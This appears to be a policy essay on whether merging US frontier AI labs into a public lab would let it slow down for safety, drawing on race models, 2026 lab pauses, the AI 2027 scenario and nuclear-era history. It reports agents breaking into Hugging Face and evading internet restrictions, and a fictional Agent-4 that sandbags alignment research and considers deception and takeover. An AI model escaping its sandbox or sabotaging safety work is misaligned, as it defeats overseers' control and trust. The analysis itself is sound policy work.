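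*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed, and beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do this because "other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. The model also allows for a cautious government project that competes with private firms and draws them toward caution, which would be a public lab without consolidation.

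*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of a safety standard that improves at a fixed rate. The firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low and never race if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Slowing down together is harder if each firm can hide what it has built until release. A secret public lab modeled on the Manhattan Project would therefore make it harder to agree on a slowdown with its one remaining rival.

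### Patent races and the human genome

Economists have studied research races mostly as contests for a patent, and they do not agree that rivals always speed one another up. Gilbert (2006) surveys the field in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concludes that theory gives no single prediction, because the effect depends on the kind of invention and how well the inventor can keep imitators out. Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose an old process earns a monopolist $10 million a year and a new one would earn $15 million. The monopolist gains $5 million by inventing it, while a newcomer who earned nothing before would gain up to $15 million. The argument applies poorly to a public lab without customers, which has no old profits to protect.

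The size of the gap between rivals matters too. In some of the early models, a firm that falls even slightly behind gives up at once, because it can never catch up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* traces this to the assumption that nobody can overtake, and finds that rivals stay in the race when overtaking is possible, for instance because each learns of the other's progress only after a delay. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, assumes that knowledge from past research keeps its value, and finds that the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Frontier AI looks more like his model than the early ones, because labs build on what they already know and followers have not quit.

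Doraszelski's own example is the publicly funded Human Genome Project. In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the human genome first. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace in 1999. By Doraszelski's account, Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000. The public scientists had less reason to hold back than a careful AI lab would, because nobody feared a catastrophe from sequencing. But a large public project with no product to sell sped up because of one late-starting rival.

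Rivals can also slow each other down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes firms that delay releasing a product to learn from the mistakes of the first to release. That may describe some decisions about AI products, but it gives a lab no reason to delay building a more capable model that it can keep to itself.

### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic's own policy contains the most direct evidence that rivals set a lab's pace. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

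Amodei's September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treated speed similarly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not promise to slow down alone.

Zuckerberg argues that each lab can set its own pace. He wrote on X that Meta had delayed Muse, its AI agent, over safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, similarly thought a company should stop when it finds a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

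The labs' behavior that summer partly supports them. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability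 and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work while Anthropic was level with it. On September 7, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same top score, 53, on its Intelligence Index. A lab with a close rival can therefore pause, and any version of the safety case for consolidation that denies this is wrong.

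But these were repairs after the labs' own systems had misbehaved, and the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. Losing control of an agent is embarrassing and legally risky for a company, so it has reason to stop even if nobody else does. That reason is weaker before anything has gone wrong. In Gan's scenarios, the gap between racing and a common rule is 51 months, and even a common rule limited to a 12-month delay would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 47 percent.

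Zuckerberg's case for self-restraint, as Business Standard reported it, was that users would avoid agents that did not follow their instructions and that companies were liable for harm. These pressures work well for faults that customers can notice, but less well for the harms that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, many of which fall on people who never bought the product.

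Gan estimates that if one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, because they expect its rivals to slow down in response. Both models imply that one lab's restraint does some good, but they differ on how much, and the 2026 pauses were too brief to settle the question.

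### The rivals a merger would remove

A merger of every American frontier company would remove the tightest race. OpenAI and Anthropic were tied in September, and the Armstrong model predicts almost no safety when the strongest team has almost no lead. After the merger, the public lab's lead would be the American lead over China, which AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months.

A partial merger would do much less. If the government took over only OpenAI and Anthropic, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, the public lab would still compete with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. That would leave four labs instead of five, and Gan finds that four race just as hard as five. A full merger would also need a rule against newcomers, because researchers could otherwise leave the public lab, raise money and rent chips from cloud companies to start again. Forethought's *An international project to develop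 AGI* would have member countries ban any training run above 10^27 operations outside the project unless the project approved it. The project could adjust that limit, which it would have to do as better algorithms got more capability from the same computation.

The public lab would also contain teams that compete for chips, promotion and credit. They are the least worrying rivals, since colleagues lose little when another team in the same lab succeeds, and in the Armstrong model zero enmity produces complete safety however many teams there are. Managers can also order a team to stop. Sharing findings immediately may be a further safeguard. In Gan's analysis of open publication, if every lab sees every finding at once, nobody can get ahead, and labs slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Such sharing is easier inside one institution than among companies, though strict security compartments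 would interfere with it.

Contractors could revive the rivalry. Forethought's international project would hire "one or more companies" to build its AI. If two companies expected the larger contract to go to whichever made faster progress, the government would be funding another race between them.

### The rivals that would remain

Chinese labs are the main reason to doubt that consolidation would leave no rivals. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, uses the merger regulators' index, which adds up the squares of market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index is near 500 among the firms that make AI models, which indicates a competitive market, but above 5,000 when market shares are grouped by country. Two countries with half the market each would score 5,000. A national merger would therefore replace competition among many firms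 with something close to competition between two states.

That could make the race more intense. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind more often chose fast, unsafe development over slower, safe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Officials might behave similarly with much more at stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind another country. Neither is evidence of what Beijing would do, and an experiment with volunteers is a weak guide to governments. But both suggest that a rival several months behind may be reckless.

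Open-weight developers publish their trained models, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify them. Several of the strongest developers are Chinese, so the two groups overlap. Xiaomi said in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of two other Chinese models with scores of 45 and 44, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at the end of the month with 58. The gap of about 12 points does not convert directly into months, because scores do not rise at a steady rate, and the comparison omits any stronger model that a Chinese company has kept private.

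An open-weight developer sets the pace even if it never tries to reach the threshold first. Once it publishes a model near the threshold, every group with enough chips can start from that model. A public lab would then face many weak rivals as well as one strong one. A U.S. ban on open releases would not reach developers abroad.

Other states have no lab near the frontier, but some control supplies that every lab needs. The same concentration index is 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, 9,804 for gallium, a metal used in electronics, and at its maximum for the lithography machines that print chip patterns. Forethought imagines that allied countries left out of an American AGI project could threaten to withhold chips and machines from the United States or supply them to China. They could also build their own project, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke into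 a market led by Boeing. Forethought admits that these threats seem far-fetched today, but they could become credible if governments believed that AGI was close.

A state can also put pressure on a lab without building one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage warns that a country may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Kreps argues in the same volume that the real danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments may misjudge what others have, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. If she is right, a public lab that went slowly in secret might alarm other states as much as one that hurried, so they would need to be able to see its slow pace.

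### How copying and theft shorten a gap

If rivals can copy a public lab's work, a lead measured today overstates the time the lab would have. Foreign labs can pick up ideas the same ways American companies learn from each other. They can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. A public lab without customers would prevent much of this distillation, because outsiders could not query its models. It would probably also publish less. By making copying harder, ending product work could lengthen the lab's lead.

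Suppose, though, that each advance still reaches a foreign lab after six months, and that the foreign lab has enough chips to use it. If the public lab reaches the threshold in month 24, the foreign lab gets there by month 30, even if it would have needed until month 42 working alone. The public lab's extra speed makes both labs arrive earlier but leaves the gap at six months. Moving faster lengthens a leader's lead only over rivals that do their own research. To gain a longer lead over a rival that mostly copies, the leader has to keep its secrets better.

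Theft can remove the gap. A thief who copies a trained model's files gets the model without doing the research behind it. Running it still takes chips, and improving it takes the knowledge of the staff who made it, so the thief may not keep up for long. But if the stolen model is at the threshold, the public lab loses its reason to believe that it can wait safely. A single lab would be easier to guard than five, but also a more attractive target, since it would hold everything worth stealing.

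Forethought proposes to deal with theft through security and incentives. The project would encrypt its models and divide the decryption among the founding members, so that no country could unlock them alone. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits and access to some of its models, provided they did not attack it or train large models without permission. Countries that broke those conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The incentives matter more for pace because they give other states a reason not to race at all.

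### National or international

A national public lab would have almost no rivals at home but would still have foreign ones. The merger would probably widen the lead at first by pooling compute, but copying would limit the gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so some countries might also speed up in response. A national lab could then expect to choose its own pace for some months, with the number depending mostly on China and on the lab's security.

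An international lab could come closer to having no rivals, depending on who joined. Forethought's version would begin with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. These countries would seek at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that the project could slow down or pause for a few months at a time during the most dangerous period. The coalition could deny chips to anyone who trained large models outside it, whereas a single country would need its suppliers' consent to do so. That makes it better than a national lab at keeping rivals well behind.

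The plan would still leave China outside at first. Forethought's draft treaty invites China to join later as a non-founding member with a share of the votes, but the United States would hold 52 percent, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. China might prefer its own lab to a minority stake in an American-led one. Forethought calls the plan a best guess and worries that it would bring poor decisions and bureaucracy. It has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, because it now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI software will improve less explosively than it had thought and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

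Only an international lab that included China, or a treaty under which China verifiably limited its own training, would make the premise of "no rivals" nearly true. These are also the hardest arrangements to negotiate, and a national merger could be faster. A national lab built as a first step toward an international one could offer other countries a share before they committed to racing. Starting it in secret, with the stated aim of beating China, would make the international lab harder to achieve.

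## Arrival date, lead and time for safety work

A public lab might be able to choose its own pace for some months. But if it reached the threshold much earlier than the companies would have, waiting might only make up for the time lost by arriving early. Whether O4, the premise that sooner means less safe, still holds after such a wait depends on what we measure.

The objector measures how soon superhuman AI arrives, and the defender measures how long the lab waits at the threshold. The arrival date determines how much time everyone has to prepare, including legislatures, hospitals and researchers outside the lab. A lab that reaches the threshold in 2028 and waits a year does worse on the objector's measure than one that reaches it in 2030 and waits a month, but much better on the defender's.

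The arrival date and the lead are both relevant to the usual reasons for slowing AI down. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a slowdown might be justified if AI progress outruns safety and security measures, or if society is not ready to integrate AI. Waiting at the threshold mostly helps with safety measures. Preparing society takes longer, so it depends more on the arrival date.

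### Why a faster lab might race less

Forethought makes the most developed argument that speed could help. It reasons that a larger American lead over China gives the United States less reason to race, so a merger that sped up the western projects could leave more time to pause when pausing does the most good.

Forethought, which leans against centralization overall, also lists ways this could fail. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently, and the lead would then stay the same or shrink. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead. Forethought does not estimate how large these effects would be.

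A lead can also last longer than its length suggests if the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. In his main scenario, the rival starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. Copying therefore keeps the lead short while the leader is advancing but makes it last longer once the leader stops. Gan fitted his model to the 12-month estimate, which comes from AI Futures Project, so the model offers an explanation for the estimate but doesn't confirm it. With as much compute as the leader, the same rival would catch up in 4.4 months.

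The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan finds that some rules that delay a leader late in its progress toward superhuman AI reduce the risk from the leader's own systems but raise the risk for the world, because the rival catches up when both have very capable systems.

### Consolidation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that uses consolidation to make room for safety work. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using it, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

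In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to older models. It then trains a weaker system that reasons in plain English, so people can read its plans. Meanwhile the Chinese lab closes the gap. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. By January 2028 the project has a system that is aligned with its goals and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. A month later it is pulling ahead of China again.

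In this story, the merger comes after the decision to slow down and makes it feasible. OpenBrain's two-month lead was too short for a safety detour of about three months, but with five times its rival's compute it could move fast enough to regain the lead afterwards.

The story is not evidence that a merger would work out this way. *AI 2027* is a scenario, and its slowdown ending is what its authors think would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same point as the race ending. They say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although they think slowing down was the better choice. The ending also depends on the heads of the other companies cooperating, the new alignment method working within a few months, and China considering war but deciding against it.

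In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. As Gan describes the plan, frontier development pauses in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restarts in 2040. The plan therefore combines a later arrival date with a long time at the threshold. It relies on an agreement with China to make both possible and does not need one American lab to be far ahead.

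### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Without consolidation, the leading American lab reaches the threshold in month 24, an American rival in month 27 and a Chinese lab in month 33. The leader can spend three months at the threshold, and moves on when its American rival arrives in month 27.

If the government merges the American labs into a public lab that works 1.5 times as fast as today's leader, the public lab reaches the threshold in month 16, 17 months ahead of China. That speed is toward the upper end of the range that pooled chips and bureaucratic losses would allow. Spending as long at the threshold as today's leader would takes three months, or 18 percent of the lead. Waiting until month 27, when today's leader would move on, takes 11 months, or 65 percent of the lead.

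If China reacts to the merger by speeding up and arrives in month 25, the public lab's lead is only nine months. Spending three months at the threshold would use a third of that lead. Matching today's date becomes impossible, because China would reach the threshold two months before month 27.

| Case | Public lab arrives | China arrives | Lead | Share of lead needed to match today's time at the threshold | Share of lead needed to match today's date |
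|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public lab 1.5 times as fast | Month 16 | Month 33 | 17 months | 18% | 65% |
| Same, and China speeds up | Month 16 | Month 25 | 9 months | 33% | Impossible |
| Public lab no faster than the companies | Month 24 | Month 33 | 9 months | 33% | 33% |
| Public lab 0.8 times as fast | Month 30 | Month 33 | 3 months | 100% | None, as it arrives later |

A public lab that was no faster than the companies would still have a nine-month lead, because the merger removes the American rival three months behind and leaves China as the nearest competitor. The extra speed adds eight months to that lead if China does not speed up. If China also speeds up by eight months, the lead returns to nine months and the extra speed only makes the arrival date earlier.

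The public lab can match the date only if China arrives after month 27, no matter how early the lab itself gets there.

The 65 percent is an underestimate if the date that matters is the arrival of superhuman AI itself, because a lab that is still 1.5 times as fast after it leaves the threshold will also cover the remaining distance in less time. If the companies needed 18 months for that distance, the length of a full-speed takeoff in Gan's main scenario, and the public lab needed 12, the public lab would have to wait at the threshold until month 33 to produce superhuman AI on the same date as the companies. Waiting that long would use up its entire lead.

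The example also assumes that today's leader would use its three months. If the leader instead continued past the threshold in month 24 without pausing, the public lab would spend more time at the threshold than the leader even if it waited only a week. To continue no earlier than the leader, it would have to wait eight months, or 47 percent of its lead.

### What a month of safety work is worth

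How long the public lab should wait depends on the value of the months it gives up by arriving early. Suppose a month of safety work before the threshold is worth a fraction *q* of a month at the threshold. The public lab loses eight early months, so to end up with as much useful safety work as today's leader it must spend

3 + 8*q* months at the threshold.

If early work is worthless, *q* is 0 and three months is enough, as the defender's measure implies. If early work is just as good, *q* is 1 and the lab needs 11 months, as the objector's measure implies. The two measures are the ends of one scale, and the two sides disagree partly about where *q* lies on it.

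There are good reasons to think it is well below 1. At the threshold, researchers can examine the dangerous system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. They can also use its help, since an AI able to run a lab's research could in principle do safety research too. A lab that stops improving its models also frees the chips it was using to improve them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much the freed chips would speed up safety work. In its scenario, a lab at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. If the lab pauses and moves the capability research compute to safety, its safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, so an ordinary month of earlier work would be worth 46 percent of a month at the threshold. The public lab would need about 6.7 months at the threshold, or 39 percent of its lead.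 If only half of what researchers learned from weaker systems still applied, it would need about 4.9 months, or 29 percent. If China sped up, these shares would rise to 74 and 54 percent.

These results follow from Gan's assumptions, and as he points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. But they suggest that a public lab would have to wait considerably longer than today's leader before its speed became harmless.

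The result also depends on what the lab does while it waits at the threshold. If it gave all its compute to users, as companies might under the pause AI Futures Project proposes, safety knowledge in Gan's scenario would grow at half its usual rate. A month of waiting there would then be worth less than a month of ordinary work before the lab reached the threshold.

AI systems could also help less with safety work than they seem to. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the alignment research most likely to expose it, and its developers end up using older models that they trust more. Safety work that depends on a dangerous system's cooperation may go slowly during the months that are supposed to be most productive.

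A lab that waits also has to live with the system it has built, which might cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Gan weighs this danger against the benefit of learning. The value of a month's pause is

(safety knowledge gained in the month) × (danger still ahead) − (danger of keeping the current system for the month).

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe in his main scenario corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At the start of the 18-month takeoff, a one-month pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value then falls because the current system becomes more dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good.

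In this model, pausing early is better than waiting for stronger systems, except under particular conditions. A year's pause at the very start, with the research chips moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If stronger systems make safety research three times as productive and half of earlier knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause is month 9. The gain is still small, because the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent with a pause at month 9 and 30 percent with a pause at the start. The comparison between early and late pauses is more useful than the percentages, which all depend on the assumed 75 percent.

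Some proposals for pacing focus almost entirely on safety work rather than the arrival date. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes pacing as moving research effort into making further automation of AI research safer. It accepts that AI might still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today.

### What needs calendar time

IFP also argues, in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that its preferred form of pacing will be impossible to implement without preparation now. The same is true of a pause at the threshold. Before the dangerous system exists, someone has to decide who can order the pause, how inspectors will check it and what the lab should do with the time.

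AI Futures Project's plan leaves six years between the agreement in 2029 and the pause in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that the equipment for checking compliance would add perhaps only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. But governments would still have to negotiate the terms, install the equipment and learn to trust its readings. Legislators also need time to write and pass laws, and regulators need time to hire staff who understand the technology. Defenses against AI-assisted attacks require people to fix vulnerable software, build up medical supplies and test both.

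For work of this kind, a month before the threshold is about as useful as a month at it, so *q* is close to 1 and the arrival date matters more. The illustrative public lab would have to use 65 percent of its lead to give institutions as much time to prepare as they have now. If it waited only three months, they would have eight months less than they have now, however good the lab's own safety research was.

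A public lab could also leave society less prepared by ending product work. People learn what AI can do partly by using it. In *AI 2027*, officials, journalists and academics keep underestimating progress, in part because very few of them have access to the newest systems. A public lab with no customers would make that problem worse unless it showed its systems to outsiders in some other way.

Extra time is useful only if someone uses it, and delay hurts anyone whom superhuman AI might have helped, for example by curing a disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recently argued, from the point of view of people already alive, mostly in favor of moving quickly. Haggstrom, a Swedish statistician, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. They disagree about how much risk the benefits justify, and O4 could be true whichever of them is right.

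### If nobody recognizes the threshold

Even a lab that intends to wait at the threshold has to know when it has reached that point. The evidence in *AI 2027* is ambiguous. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their safety work, as if they had been holding back. Probes of its internals suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but the probes have given false alarms before. Some executives and researchers call the evidence inconclusive and point out that the Chinese lab is only two months behind.

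Most of the real pauses in 2026 followed obvious incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A system that became dangerous while behaving well in every test would give no such warning.

A late warning does more harm at a faster lab. If it takes four months to recognize and agree that a system is dangerous, a lab working 1.5 times as fast will go as far past the danger threshold in that time as a company would in six months. Progress may also speed up during the takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the takeoff takes 15 months, and the second half, which carries three-quarters of the danger, takes three. A lab that recognized the danger only at the halfway point would be almost too late for a pause to help. A public lab moving 1.5 times as fast would reach that point in month 10 and have two months left before the takeoff ended.

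If the companies and the public lab would both miss the threshold, neither spends any time there. The public lab arrives eight months sooner, with eight fewer months of safety work, and O4 is correct without qualification.

The possibility of missing the threshold also makes arriving early a greater disadvantage. Suppose any lab has a 50 percent chance of recognizing the threshold in time, and *q* is 0.46, as in the calculation from Gan's scenario. The public lab loses its eight early months for certain but has only an even chance to recover them. To make up for the loss on average, it would have to wait about 10.4 months whenever it did recognize the threshold, instead of 6.7, which would take 61 percent of a 17-month lead. If China sped up, the lead would be too short for that wait.

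A lab can reduce this risk by slowing down before anyone is sure the threshold is near. Slowing down delays the arrival date, bringing it closer to what it would have been without consolidation, and gives up some of the lead that the extra speed created.

### Compute that builds up while a lab holds back

In the milder version of the own-pace reply, a public lab goes slowly from the start. A common objection is that chips would pile up while it held back, making progress more abrupt once it sped up. AI policy researchers often call this unused capacity an *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how quickly leading labs could improve their systems if willing and allowed. One measure of abruptness is takeoff speed, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord base on the time between a roughly human-level system and one that far exceeds people in almost every area. That time might be months,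 weeks or even days in a fast takeoff, and years or decades in a slow one.

AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. A public lab could easily meet the first condition, because a new president could undo its restraint in a day.

Progress after a pause would probably make up only part of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, a year's growth in compute doubles the speed of research. By his formula, a lab that paused at the threshold for the first 12 months and then resumed at full speed would need about 11 more months to reach superhuman AI, instead of 18. It would get there around month 23, about five months later than without the pause. The faster progress would give overseers less time to react to each new system.

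Whether a faster climb would also be more dangerous depends on how danger relates to speed. In Gan's model, the risk from each advance depends on its size, not its speed, so a faster climb is safer because the lab spends less time with each dangerous system. A year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learned nothing from it, but a pause that began after about month 13 would raise the chance. Gan notes that an early pause could also add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. AI Futures Project has a similar worry that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

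A lab does not have to use all the chips it has accumulated. After a year's wait, the lab in Gan's scenario could follow its original path at the original speed with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research or let the public use it. Rivals are harder to control, because their stocks of chips grow too. If both sides paused, the follower in Gan's scenario would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning but only 5.7 months two years later, so a long wait becomes less secure as it goes on.

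The build-up argument gives no reason to choose between going slowly before the threshold and waiting at it. In the worked example, a public lab that arrived in month 16 and waited 11 months would move on in month 27, and so would one that held back, arrived in month 24 and waited three months. The world's stock of chips would be the same in both cases. If the stock quadrupled every year, it would be about 2.5 times as large in month 27 as in month 19, when a fast lab that waited only three months would move on. Anyone who fears an abrupt takeoff therefore has a reason to prefer the earlier date, and keeping the later date means accepting the larger stock.

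## Whether a government lab would use its freedom to slow down

Someone has to decide to use a public lab's lead for safety work, however long that lead is. The own-pace reply assumes that the lab would choose a safer pace than the companies do (R3), but a government that can wait may still prefer to hurry. Three earlier projects of the same general kind had some freedom over their pace, and all three sped up.

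### Three projects that sped up

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 Alsos, a military intelligence unit that followed the front through Europe, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted confirmation, and he got it in April 1945, when Alsos seized Germany's main stock of uranium and several of its leading physicists. The project continued after Germany surrendered on May 8, and it tested its first bomb on July 16.

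Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff never tried harder to speed up than in the months between the surrender and the bombing of Japan. They hurried partly because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, had left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many others with similar doubts stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and some feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

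The Manhattan Project therefore lost the rival that had justified its speed and carried on for other reasons. A public lab founded to stay ahead of China might do the same if China fell far behind. But the war with Japan continued, and American leaders believed delay would cost lives, so they still faced outside pressure.

A better test is what the United States did when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. It went slowly for most of that time, which a defender of the own-pace reply could cite, but caution had little to do with it. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and only a small group at Los Alamos worked on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The pace was slow mainly because many scientists had gone back to their universities, the reactors that made plutonium were having technical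 trouble, and budgets had shrunk after the war. The CIA also thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953.

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. In their report of October 30, 1949, the advisers estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present, including Oppenheimer as chairman, advised against it. Six wanted the country never to build the weapon and argued that its atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The commissioners then voted three to two against the program.

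Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress had pressed for the weapon. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, recalled that the deciding meeting took seven minutes and that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first test to see whether the Soviet Union would agree to a ban. Truman reportedly would have preferred to hold the test after the presidential election on November 4, but he didn't order a delay, and it went ahead on November 1.

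When Truman made his decision, the United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had tested one. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have safely followed the committee's advice, since it could have caught up soon after any Soviet success. If York was right, Truman had time to wait. The size of the American lead seems to have mattered less to him than learning that the Soviets were closer than expected.

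The Human Genome Project was neither a wartime effort nor a weapons program, but Doraszelski's account shows that it sped up after Celera arrived. The project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced that Celera, his new company, would sequence the genome in three years. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funded much of the work in Britain, doubled its contribution. That October the American agencies adopted a plan that put a rough draft ahead of the finished sequence, and in March 1999 they moved the draft's target date up to the spring of 2000. President Clinton announced both teams' drafts on June 26, 2000, and the public project completed its more accurate version in April 2003.

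The public Human Genome Project postponed the slow work of closing gaps and correcting errors so that it could release a draft sooner. The nearest equivalent to that work at an AI lab would be safety testing. Besides wanting glory, the project's scientists feared that Celera would patent genes or charge for access to the sequence, and they wanted to put the data in public hands first. A public AI lab's staff could just as sincerely believe that the world would be safer if they developed advanced AI before China did.

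### Where the comparisons fail

A government has a stronger reason for caution with superhuman AI than Truman had with the nuclear bomb, because an AI that escaped control would threaten its owner as well as other people, while a bomb mainly threatens the people it is dropped on. The Manhattan Project did face one danger to its owner, the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Its physicists calculated that this could not happen, and the project went ahead. But that calculation took almost no time, and nobody knows how to do an equivalent one for AI.

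The advisers in 1949 also asked for more than a safety pause. Most of them wanted the country to give up the hydrogen bomb for good, which is much harder for a president to accept than a six-month delay that leaves the lead intact.

None of these projects both posed a known danger to its owner and had no rivals. The years from 1945 to 1949 come closest, and they suggest that a government without a visible rival may go slowly by default but speed up once one appears. Three examples cannot establish how often that happens, and projects that raced are easier to remember than projects that nobody finished.

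### Pressures inside a state project

If the government defines the lab's mission as beating China, every pause looks like a failure to carry it out. The enmity term *e* from *Racing to the Precipice*, which runs from 0 (indifferent to who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster), gives a simple way to see the effect. Suppose that a pause cuts the chance of disaster by *a* and raises the chance that the rival wins by *b*. The pause is then worth

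*a* − *e* × *b*.

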